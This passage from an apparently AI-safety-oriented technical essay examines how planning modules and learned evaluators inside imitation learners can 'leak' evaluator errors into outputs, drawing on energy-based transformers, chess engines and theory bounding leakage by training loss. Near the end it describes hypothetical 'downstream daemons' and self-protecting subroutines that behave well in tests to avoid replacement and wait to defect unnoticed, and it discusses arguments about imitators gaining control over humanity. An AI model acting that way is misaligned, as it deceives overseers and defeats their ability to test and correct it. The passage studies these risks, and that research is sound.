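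| q | Turning point of the energy | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9:00 | 9:00 | 9:00 | 9:00 |
| 0.5 | 9:20 | 9:00 | 9:10 | 9:20 |
| 0.8 | 10:47 | 9:00 | 9:21 | 10:29 |
| 1.5 | 7:12 (a maximum) | 9:00 | 9:54 | 5:20, two days later |

All four networks have zero loss on this example. Only the first evaluator gives its best score to the dispatcher's choice. The third scores 10:47 best, and its search returns the right answer because it stops early. The fourth has no best time, since its energy keeps falling the later the van leaves.

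A more varied search during training rules out some of these evaluators. If the network has to be right after both two steps and three, the third step must not move the candidate, so the slope at 9:00 must be zero. Of the four evaluators, only the first meets this condition. Starting the search from several different times also rules out the other three, because their end points depend on the start. Neither change constrains the energy at departure times that no training search comes near. The energy there depends on the network's structure and the course of training. For example, if every search in training started in the morning, an evaluator with a second, deeper valley at 15:00 would fit equally well.

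As long as the network runs the same search on familiar requests, the evaluator's wrong scores for plans the search does not reach cause no leakage. They can affect the output when someone gives the search more steps or a new starting point, or when an unusual request leads it to plans it has not reached before.

### End points that are not minima

Real networks do learn evaluators like those in the lower rows of the table. In *The Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method*, Amos and Yarats (2019) trained an energy network on a small synthetic regression problem by backpropagating the error through gradient descent. The energy overfitted to the number of steps, and they warn that with this kind of training the final answer may not even be a local minimum. *NOVAS* (2020) uses the same benchmark with ten steps and reports that the network predicted well, with a very low loss, but its energy did not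 reflect the true relationship between inputs and outputs.

Amos and Yarats got a more reasonable energy by changing the search. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of candidates from a probability distribution, scores them, keeps the best few, fits a new distribution to those and repeats. Keeping the best few is an all-or-nothing choice that has no slope that training can use, so they replaced it with weights that change gradually with the scores. This probably helped because the search compares candidates spread over a region, so many of the evaluator's scores affect the result, whereas gradient descent uses only the slopes along a single path. Amos and Yarats expect their search to end closer to a true minimum, which would let a user refine the answer later by adding iterations.

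Belanger and colleagues found it important to keep the same search settings, including the number of steps, in training and in use. Some of their experiments worked well with only three steps. They concede that such a short search may not minimize the energy, but consider this acceptable if the predictions are accurate. They even count it as an advantage that the method tunes the energy to one particular search. On the depth images, their network scored 40.4 on a standard measure of closeness to the clean picture, against 36.3 for an earlier method with a simpler model of images. Tuning the energy to one search is sensible for someone who only wants good predictions, but a poor choice for anyone who plans to reuse the evaluator or run a longer search.

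One of their training tricks constrains the evaluator further as a side effect. It sums the loss over all the intermediate candidates, weighting later ones more, so the search learns to reach the right answer early. The search must then stay there to be right at the end, which again pushes the evaluator's slope at the right answer toward zero.

Imitation training can also produce a network that does not descend the energy its designer built into it. In *NRGPT*, Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025) rearranged a GPT-style language model so that each pass through its one repeated layer is a step on an energy surface. A learned matrix scales each step. The model takes a fixed number of steps, and training requires only that the last one match the real text. Dehmamy and colleagues prove that the steps eventually lower the energy if the matrix has a certain restricted form, but the versions that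 do descend do not necessarily perform best. A network can sometimes match the text better by using its "evaluator" for something other than evaluation.

### Evaluators trained apart from the search

The older approach is to train the evaluator on good and bad answers first, then attach a search. Contrastive training lowers the energy of the overseer's answer and raises the energy of other candidates, called negatives. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) shows that a wide range of learning methods share this structure.

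In the simplest case, the model gives answer y a probability proportional to exp(−E(x, y)). The imitation loss −log p is then the energy of the overseer's answer plus the logarithm of the sum of exp(−E) over all possible answers. Reducing the first term lowers the energy of that answer. Reducing the second raises the energy of every other candidate in proportion to the probability the model currently gives it. Exact training would therefore correct any bad candidate's mistakenly low energy. But nobody can sum over all possible routes or sentences, so in practice training uses only a sample of the other candidates, called negatives.

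The result then depends on where the sampled negatives come from. If an evaluator misjudges one candidate in a thousand, 500 random negatives for a request have about a 39 percent chance of including a misjudged one. A search over 10,000 candidates is almost certain to find one. The search finds errors that training never penalized because it examines many more candidates than training did.

Searching the evaluator itself for negatives closes part of this gap. An earlier method by Belanger and McCallum required every wrong answer to have a higher energy than the right answer, by a margin that grew with how wrong the answer was. For each training example, a search sought the candidate that most violated this requirement, and training then corrected it. In principle this constrains all candidates, whereas training through a search constrains only those on the search path. But if violations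 exist and the search finds none, the loss is zero and the errors remain. Belanger and colleagues found the method unstable and hard to tune on complicated energies, and their end-to-end training was considerably more accurate.

The loss used to train an evaluator can affect whether a search that starts from a correct answer stays near it. *Generating Physically Consistent Molecules with Energy-Based Models* (2026) tests this by starting from 1,000 real molecules and running 500 steps of gradient descent on a learned energy. With a loss meant to place real molecules at energy minima, molecules that the network had not seen in training barely moved (a root-mean-square deviation of 0.124), and the share of stable molecules fell by 2.1 percentage points. With a second loss, the same procedure moved the molecules to false minima that correspond to no valid structure. The deviation was 143.4,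 and the share of stable molecules fell by 63 points. So even an evaluator of a kind that people use to generate molecules can lead a search away from a correct answer.

### How an Energy-Based Transformer makes a prediction

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to train an evaluator and a search together. An ordinary language model reads a text and outputs probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). An Energy-Based Transformer reads the text and a candidate set of these probabilities, and outputs a single energy for the pair. The candidate starts as random noise. At each step, the network computes how the energy would change with each of the candidate's roughly 50,000 numbers, then adjusts them all to lower the energy. After the last step, the usual imitation loss compares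 the candidate with the token that the overseer, here the author of the text, wrote.

Gladstone and colleagues use the same network to search for an output and to evaluate it, so they can run the search from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest energy without training a separate evaluator. They call this self-verification.

They chose this design because they doubted that contrastive training could scale. Contrastive training has to raise the energy of every possible wrong answer, and the number of wrong answers grows exponentially with the size of the output. A later result weakens that argument, at least for images. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) reports that contrastive training produced better images than unguided diffusion transformers of similar size, with comparable or less compute. The contrastively trained models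 ran 40 sampling steps in training and 60 in use. Changing the step size after training made the images sharper and more typical but less varied, so the output still depended on the search settings.

Energy-Based Transformers run far fewer search steps. Gladstone and colleagues trained most of their models with two or three, because longer searches made training unstable. Their abstract describes prediction as minimizing energy "until convergence", but two or three steps may not reach it.

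They also trained two versions. The first, built for stable training, computes a loss at every step and does not send the error back between steps. Many of the results on how performance improves with scale came from this version, including growth rates up to 35 percent higher than those of a standard transformer. They estimate that it needed about 6.7 times the training computation of a standard transformer of the same size. The second version, used in the language experiments with longer searches, computes the loss only after the last step and sends the error back between steps.

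### Smoothing the energy

Gladstone and colleagues found that the second version needed additional techniques to benefit from a longer search, and they used three. They stored earlier candidates in a replay buffer so that training could resume from them, which imitates a longer search. They added random noise at each step to push the candidate off the direct path and into regions that training would otherwise leave undefined. They also randomly varied the step size and the number of steps.

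To see what each technique contributed, they removed the techniques one at a time and tested the models on Dyck Languages, a bracket-matching benchmark that differs greatly from the training text. The table gives the percentage improvement in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token.

| Training | Gain from more steps | Gain from more steps and self-verification |
|---|---|---|
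| All techniques | 7.19 | 18.7 |
| Fixed step size | −1.47 | 0.19 |
| Fixed number of steps | 0.00 | 9.65 |
| No noise | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| No replay buffer | 14.8 | 17.8 |

The second and third rows fit the departure-time example. With a fixed step size, the extra steps made predictions slightly worse, and with a fixed number of steps they did not improve them. There is no reason to expect an evaluator that has been used with only one search to work with another.

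The other two techniques are harder to judge. Removing the noise more than doubled the gain from extra steps, and removing the replay buffer doubled it. Gladstone and colleagues explain that noise spreads the training over more of the energy surface, which hurts a single search but helps when the network can choose among several candidates. But the full recipe's advantage in that setting is small (18.7 against 17.8 without the buffer) and comes from one benchmark. The figures also measure each model's gain over its own performance with a short search, so they do not show which model predicted best in the end.

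### More steps and unfamiliar data

Longer searches and self-verification improved perplexity by up to 29 percent across four datasets unlike the training text. The standard transformer did not improve, because it makes one pass per token and cannot use more. Over five datasets, gains increased roughly linearly as the data became less familiar.

If the evaluator's scores were arbitrary away from the training data, the trend should have gone the other way. The networks evidently learned something that carries over, and at these search strengths more optimization brought their predictions closer to what people had written. But the trend may also reflect a worse starting point. On an unfamiliar text, two or three steps may leave the candidate far from any good answer, so the remaining steps have more to fix. Average perplexity would also not reveal a rare, serious error.

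Energy-Based Transformers had a small advantage on unfamiliar text even apart from these gains. One model had higher (worse) perplexity than a standard transformer on the training corpus (33.4 against 31.4), but lower perplexity on three of four other datasets, including grade-school mathematics (43.3 against 49.6).

The image experiments support the same conclusion. Gladstone and colleagues trained networks to remove a set amount of noise from photographs, then tested them with twice as much, as measured on their diffusion scale. On the closeness measure used for the depth images, the Energy-Based Transformer scored 23.3 and a diffusion transformer 19.6. At the noise level used in training, the scores were 27.3 and 26.6. The Energy-Based Transformer used only three passes, compared with 300 for the diffusion transformer, so this result is little evidence of what a long search would do.

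The method fails when one request has many good answers. When the networks were trained to draw pictures from captions, they often produced blurs. Hundreds of photographs may share a caption like "giraffe with a long neck", and training shapes a valley around each. Gladstone and colleagues believe that the valleys merge into one, with its lowest point at an average of the pictures. The search would then settle on an image that resembles none of the overseers' answers. The language models avoid this problem because their candidate is a set of probabilities, and averaging several good answers minimizes the loss.

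### The claim about adversarial errors

When developers train an evaluator separately from the model that generates answers, a search can find bad answers that the evaluator scores highly. Gladstone and colleagues state that combining the two in one network resolves this problem. Their claim has a sound argument behind it, because a search that reaches such an answer during training ends in the wrong place, which raises the loss, and training then corrects the evaluator's score for that answer. An evaluator trained on a fixed set of negatives doesn't get this correction.

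Their experiments support a narrower conclusion. On Dyck Languages, the gain from using the best of five candidates instead of a single candidate rose from 4–8 percent to 10–14 percent as the amount of training data grew, but they did not see this trend on their other benchmarks. On ordinary text, the best of ten candidates was sometimes worse than the best of two early in training, probably because the search had found a bad candidate with a low energy. With more data, the best of ten did better.

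The second experiment shows selection for evaluator errors, on a small scale, in a network with the combined design. The design therefore did not prevent such errors, although more training made them less harmful. It is unknown whether the design helped at all, because neither experiment included a separately trained judge for comparison, and any evaluator might improve in the same way with more data.

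A search over ten candidates is also too weak to expose a rare flaw. Training pulls each end point toward the right token, but it never compares the energies of two end points, so the loss doesn't test whether energy is a good way to choose between them. If the energy surface has a single valley, the lower of two candidates is usually the better one, but if it has several, the loss doesn't ensure that the deepest is the right one.

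Independent tests would help, but Rudraraju (2026) noted in *Energy-Based Transformers* that no independent laboratory had published a replication of *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* in the ten months since its release in July 2025. The paper was meanwhile presented as a talk at ICLR 2026, and its abstract there keeps the main figures of 35 and 29 percent. NRGPT comes from a different group, but it changes the architecture too much to count as a replication.

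### Imitators with built-in planners

Robot planners learn a model of the world as well as a cost function. Both can be wrong and the planner can still produce the expert's actions.

Suppose a cart stands x meters from its target. A planner chooses a push u, predicts that the cart will end up at x + bu, and minimizes (x + bu)² + ru², where b is the assumed strength of a push and r is the weight on effort. The best push is −bx/(b² + r). An expert with b = 1 and r = 1 pushes by −x/2. A learned planner with b = 0.5 and r = 0.75 chooses the same push at every position, so its imitation loss is zero, although it underestimates the cart's response by half and has the wrong weight on effort.

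If both planners plan two pushes ahead instead of one, adding up the costs of both steps, the expert's first push becomes −0.60x and the learned planner's becomes −0.74x. Planning further ahead makes them act differently, even though no amount of one-step imitation data could tell them apart. If the designer had fixed b at its true value of 1, only r = 1 would have fitted the data, and the learned planner would have matched the expert at both horizons.

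That condition is relevant to Differentiable MPC, a 2018 method that trains a controller's cost and its model of the world by sending the imitation error back through the planning. Amos, who led that work, and Yarats later pointed out that it tested imitation only on two standard problems, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, with dynamics that were known or had few free parameters. These conditions make the expert's cost easier to recover, so success there does not show that a planner with a large learned model would recover it too.

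Universal Planning Networks, also from 2018, had much more freedom. The planner mapped camera images to points in a learned space and used gradient descent to find actions that would bring the current point close to the goal's. The whole system was trained to imitate expert actions. Its developers then used the learned distance as a reward for training other agents by reinforcement learning, which helped those agents reach new goals. So an evaluator learned through imitation can remain useful to a different optimizer, although the imitation loss did not guarantee this. It probably helped that the evaluator was a distance to the goal, which is far more restricted than an arbitrary energy.

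Implicit Behavioral Cloning (Florence et al., 2021) trains a network contrastively to give the expert's action a lower energy than sampled alternatives. The robot then searches for the action with the lowest energy. The method did well on many manipulation tasks, but Diffusion Policy, a 2023 paper that introduced a rival method, found it unstable. In that paper's tests, the energy network's training loss fell smoothly, but the actions found by the search did not get steadily closer to the expert's, and the robot's success rate fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next.

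## When the module's criterion reaches the output

An evaluator error changes what an imitator does only if training keeps the planning module despite the error and the host network passes on the mistaken choice. Both can easily happen, because a planner that is usually right lowers the loss even if it is sometimes badly wrong. The arithmetic below applies to any imitator, wherever its search takes place, but most of the measurements come from chess and Go programs whose search runs outside the network.

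### Why training keeps a flawed planner

Suppose some of the delivery firm's requests are hard, with ten plausible routes each. A network that picks a route without searching matches the dispatcher on 60 percent of them, and a network with a planning module matches on 90 percent. On another 1 percent, the module picks a route like the farm lane, which ranks first only because the evaluator scores it too high. A search through ten candidates would pick such a route about 1 percent of the time if the evaluator made this error on one candidate in a thousand. The remaining 9 percent are ordinary misses, where the module picks a sensible route that the dispatcher happened not to use.

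If each network gives its preferred route a probability equal to its success rate and divides the rest equally among the other nine, the average loss on hard requests is 1.55 nats without the module and 0.54 with it. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) Training therefore favors the network with the module, including the module's 1 percent of bad choices.

Training also favors a filter that recognizes the bad choices and falls back on guessing. Such a filter would lower the host network's loss from 0.54 to 0.51, a reduction of only 0.03 nats, compared with about 1 nat for the planner. If a tenth of all requests are hard, the filter lowers the overall average by just 0.003 nats. A network of limited size may reduce its loss more by using the same capacity for something else.

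*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) measured a trade-off of this kind in chess. The system takes the 16 most probable moves from Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves. Stockfish, a superhuman chess engine, scores them. A small network, trained only to predict the move the person played, then adjusts Maia-3's probabilities. This network acts as the host, since it learns how far to follow Stockfish's search.

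Carlson trained two versions on the same games by players rated 2800 or higher, one with the engine's scores and one without. Where the player had chosen Stockfish's top move, the scores reduced the loss by at least 21 percent. Where the player had chosen another move, they raised it by about 4 percent, presumably because the host had shifted probability toward Stockfish's top move. The two cases were about equally common, and the increases cancelled nearly half of the reductions. Overall, using the scores still lowered the loss by 3.4 percent.

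### How much leakage a given loss allows

The training loss limits how often an imitator can give exploiting answers, meaning answers that win the module's search through an evaluator error and that the overseer would never give. Let b(x) be the probability that the imitator gives such an answer to request x. All the overseer's answers must then share the remaining probability, 1 − b(x). Even if the imitator divides that remainder perfectly, each of those answers gets too little probability by a factor of 1 − b(x), which adds −ln(1 − b(x)) to the loss. Because this function curves upward, its average over all requests is at least −ln(1 − b), where b is the average share of exploiting answers. If the excess loss is e nats per answer, it follows that

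b ≤ 1 − exp(−e)

For e = 0.02, exploiting answers can make up at most 2.0 percent of the total. If the dispatcher took such a lane once in 1,000 deliveries instead of never, this limit would rise only to 2.4 percent.

The true share can be far below the bound, which an imitator reaches only if all its excess loss comes from exploiting answers. If the dispatcher in the example is perfectly predictable, the planner's excess loss on hard requests is 0.54 nats. The bound is then 42 percent, but the true share is about 1 percent.

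Excess loss is also hard to measure. A loss of 0.05 might come entirely from the dispatcher's unpredictability or entirely from the imitator's mistakes. Without knowing which, a developer has to assume the whole loss is excess. The developer also has to measure the loss on fresh requests, since a network can memorize its training examples.

The bound quickly becomes useless as answers get longer. An excess of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 500 tokens, which puts the limit on the share of exploiting answers at 99.995 percent. To lower that limit to 1 percent at the same length, the excess would have to be only 0.00002 nats per token.

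*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) bounds how much a learner's whole action sequences can differ from an expert's, given the amount of data. The expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner picks the policy with the lowest loss from a finite set Π that includes the expert's policy. After n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's sequences and the expert's is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n. This distance measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is at least as large as the share of the learner's sequences that the expert would never produce.

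The formula depends on the number of policies but not on the length of the sequence. If specifying a policy takes a million bits, the learner needs about 140 million demonstrations to guarantee a share below 1 percent. Modern networks have far more than a million bits of parameters, so the guarantee is of little use for them, although they may do much better in practice.

Both results apply only to requests like those in training. If no request is more than R times as likely in use as in training, the limit grows by a factor of R. Suppose farms receive one delivery in 2,000 during training, and the firm then opens a rural depot where they receive one in 20. R is then at least 100, so a limit of 2 percent becomes at least 200 percent, which rules nothing out. If requests that never occur in training occur in use, R is infinite.

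An imitator can avoid this problem by asking the demonstrator what to do. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), the imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and uses the leftover probability to ask. Events that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout also have an upper bound on their probability with the imitator in charge. The imitator soon asks only rarely, but the demonstrator has to remain available.

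A system that stays close to an imitator may still be far from the overseer. Suppose an imitator is unsure what the overseer would do and gives an exploiting plan a probability of 0.001. A search that always picks this plan diverges from the imitator by only 6.9 nats, but infinitely from an overseer who would never pick it. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in agents that maximize a reward under a penalty for departing from a learned imitator. They found that the penalty does not reliably keep an agent close to the behavior its designers trust.

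### Whether the host network passes the choice on

Leakage can occur only if the module's choice affects the host network's output. Four other conditions make bad choices more frequent or harder for training to correct. The errors may occur where they barely affect the loss, the network may be too small to match the overseer, the search may be stronger in use than in training, or the module may plan better than the overseer does.

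A host network can copy the module's choice, weigh it against other evidence or ignore it. To filter out bad choices, it needs a way to recognize them. Disagreement between the module and a direct guess is a poor sign of a bad choice in the 90 percent example. If the two make mistakes independently, they disagree on about 46 percent of hard requests. In those cases, the module is right about 79 percent of the time and the guess 13 percent, while only 2 percent involve an evaluator error of the dangerous kind. The host network should therefore follow the module even when they disagree. A more specific sign, such as an unusually low estimate for a road with no recorded speed, would work better, but the network has to learn it from rare examples.

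A host network can also leave much of a search unused. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. Many such models search by writing out possible moves and replies before answering. Chen and colleagues converted 9,696 of these written searches into trees and tested which parts predicted the final move.

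One predictor scored only the position immediately after each candidate move, and another used the whole tree. The first predictor did better for every language model in the study. It alone was right on 1,236 turns, compared with 512 for the full-tree predictor. Removing parts of the text also showed that the choice depended mainly on the shallow parts of the search. The deeper lookahead therefore had little effect on the output, and any errors in it would have had little effect too.

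Developers train many reasoning models with rewards for correct results, so these models are not pure imitators. Models that considered more candidate moves won more games, but looking further ahead gave no detectable additional benefit. A host network may thus use only part of a search, and evidence that a search exists does not show how much of it reaches the output.

### Errors that the loss barely registers

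An error on rare requests adds little to the average loss, even if the network makes it every time. Suppose one training request in 2,000 is for a farm that the dispatcher always reaches by the main road, but the network gives the lane a probability of 0.9 and the main road 0.1. The loss on those requests is 2.3 nats, which adds only about 0.001 nats to the average. If a tenth of all requests are hard, the planner lowers the average loss by about 0.1 nats, nearly a hundred times as much.

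The module's criterion can also affect the output when two answers are equally good. Suppose the dispatcher considers two routes equally good and uses each half the time. A perfect imitator gives each a probability of 0.5. If the module's criterion shifts the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the loss rises by 0.02 nats, while a shift to 0.51 and 0.49 raises it by only 0.0002 nats. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the shift, so small biases barely increase it.

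The effect of a small preference from the module depends on how the firm turns probabilities into routes. If the firm samples from them, a 51 percent preference barely changes the traffic. If it always uses the most probable route, every van takes the one the module prefers. If that route passes a school and the evaluator ignores the children crossing the road, the number of vans passing the school doubles. No single choice looks wrong, because the dispatcher uses that route too, but the dispatcher would not have sent every van that way.

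### A network too small to match the overseer

With unlimited capacity, a network could learn every exception the dispatcher makes on training requests, and its excess loss would approach zero. A smaller network has to leave some mistakes in place, and these will tend to be the ones that take the most capacity to correct for the least reduction in loss. For example, a single rule assigning 80 km/h to every unrecorded lane takes much less capacity to store than a list of slow lanes.

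Chess gives indirect evidence about where a planner would most help a small network. Carlson compared Maia-3 with a version more than three times as large. For players rated 900 to 1200, the larger network predicted 52.1 percent of moves and the smaller one 51.9 percent. For players rated 2500 to 2800, the figures were 61.2 and 58.8 percent. The extra size therefore improved predictions more for strong players, whose moves probably depend more on calculation.

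The engine's scores also helped most with the strongest players. Between two versions trained on the same games, adding the scores lowered the loss by 2.3 percent for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6 percent for those above 3000. A small network may therefore gain most from a planning module where the overseer plans most. But Maia-3 had few training games from players above 2600, which could explain part of the pattern. Carlson also did not test whether more of the engine's preferences reach the output when the host network is smaller.

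Making a network larger does not necessarily reduce leakage, because a larger network can also run a stronger search. The extra capacity helps only if training uses it to correct the evaluator or to recognize its errors.

### A stronger search in use than in training

During training, the host network learns how much to rely on the module at one search strength. With the one-in-a-thousand flaw, increasing the candidates from ten to 1,000 raises the share of flawed choices from about 1 percent to 63 percent. The host network has learned to follow a module that is rarely wrong in this way, and its training does not prepare it for the change. Search strength can rise even if nobody changes a setting, because a longer delivery may give the module more roads to combine.

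Looped networks apply the same layers repeatedly, and a user can change the number of loops to test what happens when a network runs more steps than it did in training. The loops refine an internal result, although that does not show that they search. In *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026), a design that rescaled the network's internal state between loops performed best at the number of loops used in training and got worse with more or fewer. Models trained without the rescaling did at least as well at that number and better at every other number.

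*dLoop* (2026) trained a language model with zero to three extra loops, and running it with more did little harm. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the model scored 78.2 percent with three extra loops, 78.1 with four and 78.4 with five. Training at several depths may have helped, as varying the number of steps did for Energy-Based Transformers. The best score was 79.2 percent with two extra loops, so adding more did not improve accuracy.

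If accuracy fell with a longer search, the search might have found evaluator errors, but *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) distinguishes three other explanations. The network may never have computed the answer, may have computed it and lost it, or may hold it in a form that later steps can't use. Whether a network keeps an answer depends on what its training required.

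Carlson tested a stronger search by replacing Stockfish's scores with scores from a deeper search, which took about 15 times as much computation, without retraining the host network. The improvement over Maia-3 rose only from 4.7 to 4.8 percent for players rated 2800 to 3000, but from 18.0 to 19.9 percent for those above 3000. More search helped, or at least did no harm, probably because Stockfish's evaluator is so accurate that searching deeper mostly finds better moves.

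### Planning better than the overseer

A faithful imitator has to copy the overseer's mistakes. Suppose the dispatcher takes the fastest route 80 percent of the time and the second fastest, through habit or miscalculation, the other 20 percent. A perfect imitator gives the two routes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A module that always finds the fastest route might lead the host network to give them 0.99 and 0.01. The network would then choose the fastest route more often than the dispatcher does, but its imitation loss would be 0.43 nats higher than the perfect imitator's.

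Chess engines play much better than people. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports how well different programs predicted human moves. Versions of Stockfish matched between 33 and 41 percent of them. Leela, an engine that combines search with a neural network trained on its own games, matched at most 46 percent. The original Maia, which learned from human games and did not search, reached 53 percent. Adding a short tree search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

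Weakening a planner does not make it more human either, because a shallow search makes different mistakes from a beginner. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited Stockfish to different search depths and found that the strongest versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including fairly weak ones.

A search can nevertheless improve the predictions if it stays close to human play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined Maia with a tree search that explored 50 lines of play per move. They varied a setting that controls how strongly Maia's predictions restrain the search. Lower settings give the search more freedom. They also ran a similar test with a network trained on professional Go games. The table gives the percentage of human moves predicted correctly.

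| Players | No search | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

In every row, giving the search a little freedom improved the predictions, but too much made them worse than no search. The best setting for the 1900-rated players gave the search more freedom than the best setting for weaker players, and it improved the predictions more. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan more deeply. The earlier result with Maia probably differed because its search had too much freedom.

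Later work fits this explanation. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), adding a search to another imitator raised its accuracy only from 55.7 to 55.9 percent. When Carlson applied the Matilda design to Go, the search made almost no difference for amateurs but lowered the loss by about 2 percent for professionals. The same planner can therefore help a network imitate one overseer but not another, and imitating an overseer that itself runs a large search would require much more planning.

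These results imply that training should limit a planner that is too strong, as long as the data show the difference. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a 2019 post by David Krueger, warns that training might recover only an approximation of human planning. For example, a person might plan a limited number of steps ahead, but the network might learn to plan without that limit. If the extra steps rarely change the answer in training, the two versions have nearly the same loss, but they could act very differently in other situations. Krueger was unsure how serious this is and acknowledged that such mistakes might be relatively harmless.

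### Cohen and Hutter's reply to the rational subroutine argument

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, respond to Krueger and several others who have argued that an imitator could cause human extinction. They argue mainly that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did would be imitating humans very poorly. They consider it implausible that a learner could master most human behavior but confuse human planning with optimal planning. They expect an advanced learning algorithm to make a small change to the learner's model if that change would make the model fit the data better.

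That reply is convincing for differences that noticeably affect the loss. It is weaker where the data do not distinguish the two kinds of planning or where the network lacks the capacity to represent the difference. An imitator close to gaining power over humanity would also be in a situation that no training example covers, so a low training loss would not guarantee that it acts as a human would.

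Cohen and Hutter also answer an argument that directly concerns planning modules, which they call the rational subroutine argument and attribute to a 2023 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In their reconstruction, a network that can simulate people reasoning about how to reach their goals must itself contain a subroutine that can reason in that way. This subroutine then finds that the best way to achieve its goals is to gain control over people, and it does so.

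The first objection is that the argument confuses human planning with optimal planning. People plan fairly well but somewhat lazily, and they do not consider using every resource in the universe. An imitator needs to reproduce this kind of planning, and the argument gives no reason why optimal planning would help it predict what people do.

Their second objection is that a plan does nothing until something carries it out. A planning subroutine takes as input a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of their effects, and it returns a plan. Suppose it finds a plan for getting computers manufactured by sending emails and using a bank account. That plan is a list of keystrokes stored in memory. No computers get made unless another part of the system sends the emails, and the argument does not show that any part would.

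Cohen and Hutter describe one exception. If the subroutine's task were to choose which values to write into that same memory, producing the plan would also carry it out. But simulating a person's reasoning does not require this task. They also argue that a subroutine that helps the network make accurate predictions does not need a more complicated model in which its choices also affect the outside world, because those choices have only ever had visible effects inside the computation.

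These objections make it unlikely that a planning module would start acting on its own. They do not rule out leakage, because the host network turns the module's result into an answer. In the route network, the lane is only data until the host network outputs it and a driver follows the directions. If an imitator has learned to write emails for someone, the first step of a bad plan may be an email that the host network writes. Human-style planning doesn't prevent this, since a module can plan with as little effort as a person and still misjudge a road.

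Cohen and Hutter also consider a subroutine with its own goals that imitates people during training only to protect itself. They argue that some other part of the network must compute what a person would do, and the subroutine only approves the result. Replacing it with a constant "yes" would work as well, so training will tend to gradually remove it. They do not regard this argument as conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture. A planning module that finds routes is different because its work reduces the loss. Training therefore tends to preserve it, along with any of its errors that add little to the loss.

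In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues are less confident about imitating people, because they think it plausibly leads a network to imitate human drives as well. They propose training a predictor to judge how probable statements are, without ever rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. They prove that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about how training works and how rare dangerous predictors are. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which training does not directly reward.

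A planning module might produce coordinated errors without any hidden goal, because the same evaluator scores the candidates for every request. One wrong rule about lanes affects every farm delivery, and training can preserve that rule because the rest of the evaluator is useful. Whether this matters for the proof depends on how often the evaluator's mistakes happen to hide harm.

### Upstream and downstream daemons

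In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano uses "daemon" for a goal-directed system that arises inside a predictor and happens to predict well, but may stop doing so when conditions change. In the discussion below the post, Christiano distinguishes two kinds of daemon by how their goals relate to the training target.

An upstream daemon pursues something that leads to the target during training. For example, evolution selected people for having descendants, but people pursue food and friendship, which used to lead to descendants. The route module is similar, though much simpler, because searching for short estimated times usually leads it to the dispatcher's route.

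A downstream daemon pursues the target only as a means to another objective. For example, a route network might have the objective of staying in use and match the dispatcher's routes only because the firm would otherwise replace it. It would keep matching them for as long as doing so helped it stay in use.

Christiano thought that upstream daemons were much more likely than downstream ones but easier to deal with. Developers can test a wide range of situations like those they care about and look for cases where the daemon's goal and the target lead to different outputs. For the route network, they might test deliveries to farms, islands and streets closed for repairs. A downstream daemon would behave well in such tests and wait for a chance to defect unnoticed. Christiano added that the two kinds are hard to separate cleanly, and that people often describe an upstream daemon turning into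 a downstream one as it becomes more capable. To tell which kind a network contains, researchers would have to measure what its planner selects for. They have begun to do this in networks that play games.

In his post, Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon, and suspected that it could not. If a daemon reasons about whether to predict well and always concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just predict well. But this argument applies only to downstream daemons. The route module never considers whether to match the dispatcher, so it has no such reasoning to remove, and its search finds the route.

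The loss limits exploitative answers equally for both kinds of daemon, as long as requests resemble those in training. Outside that range, an upstream daemon goes wrong wherever its evaluator is wrong, and broad testing has a fair chance of finding such cases. A downstream daemon could save its exploitative answers for requests that testers are unlikely to try.

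## Planners found inside trained networks

Training can produce a planning module inside a network without anyone designing it. The clearest example is a small network trained by reinforcement learning to solve puzzles. Researchers have located many of the weights it uses to build plans and choose between them. They have also found look-ahead in a chess network trained to imitate a search, and representations of upcoming rhymes in language models, but they know much less about how those networks choose among their options.

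### A network that solves box puzzles

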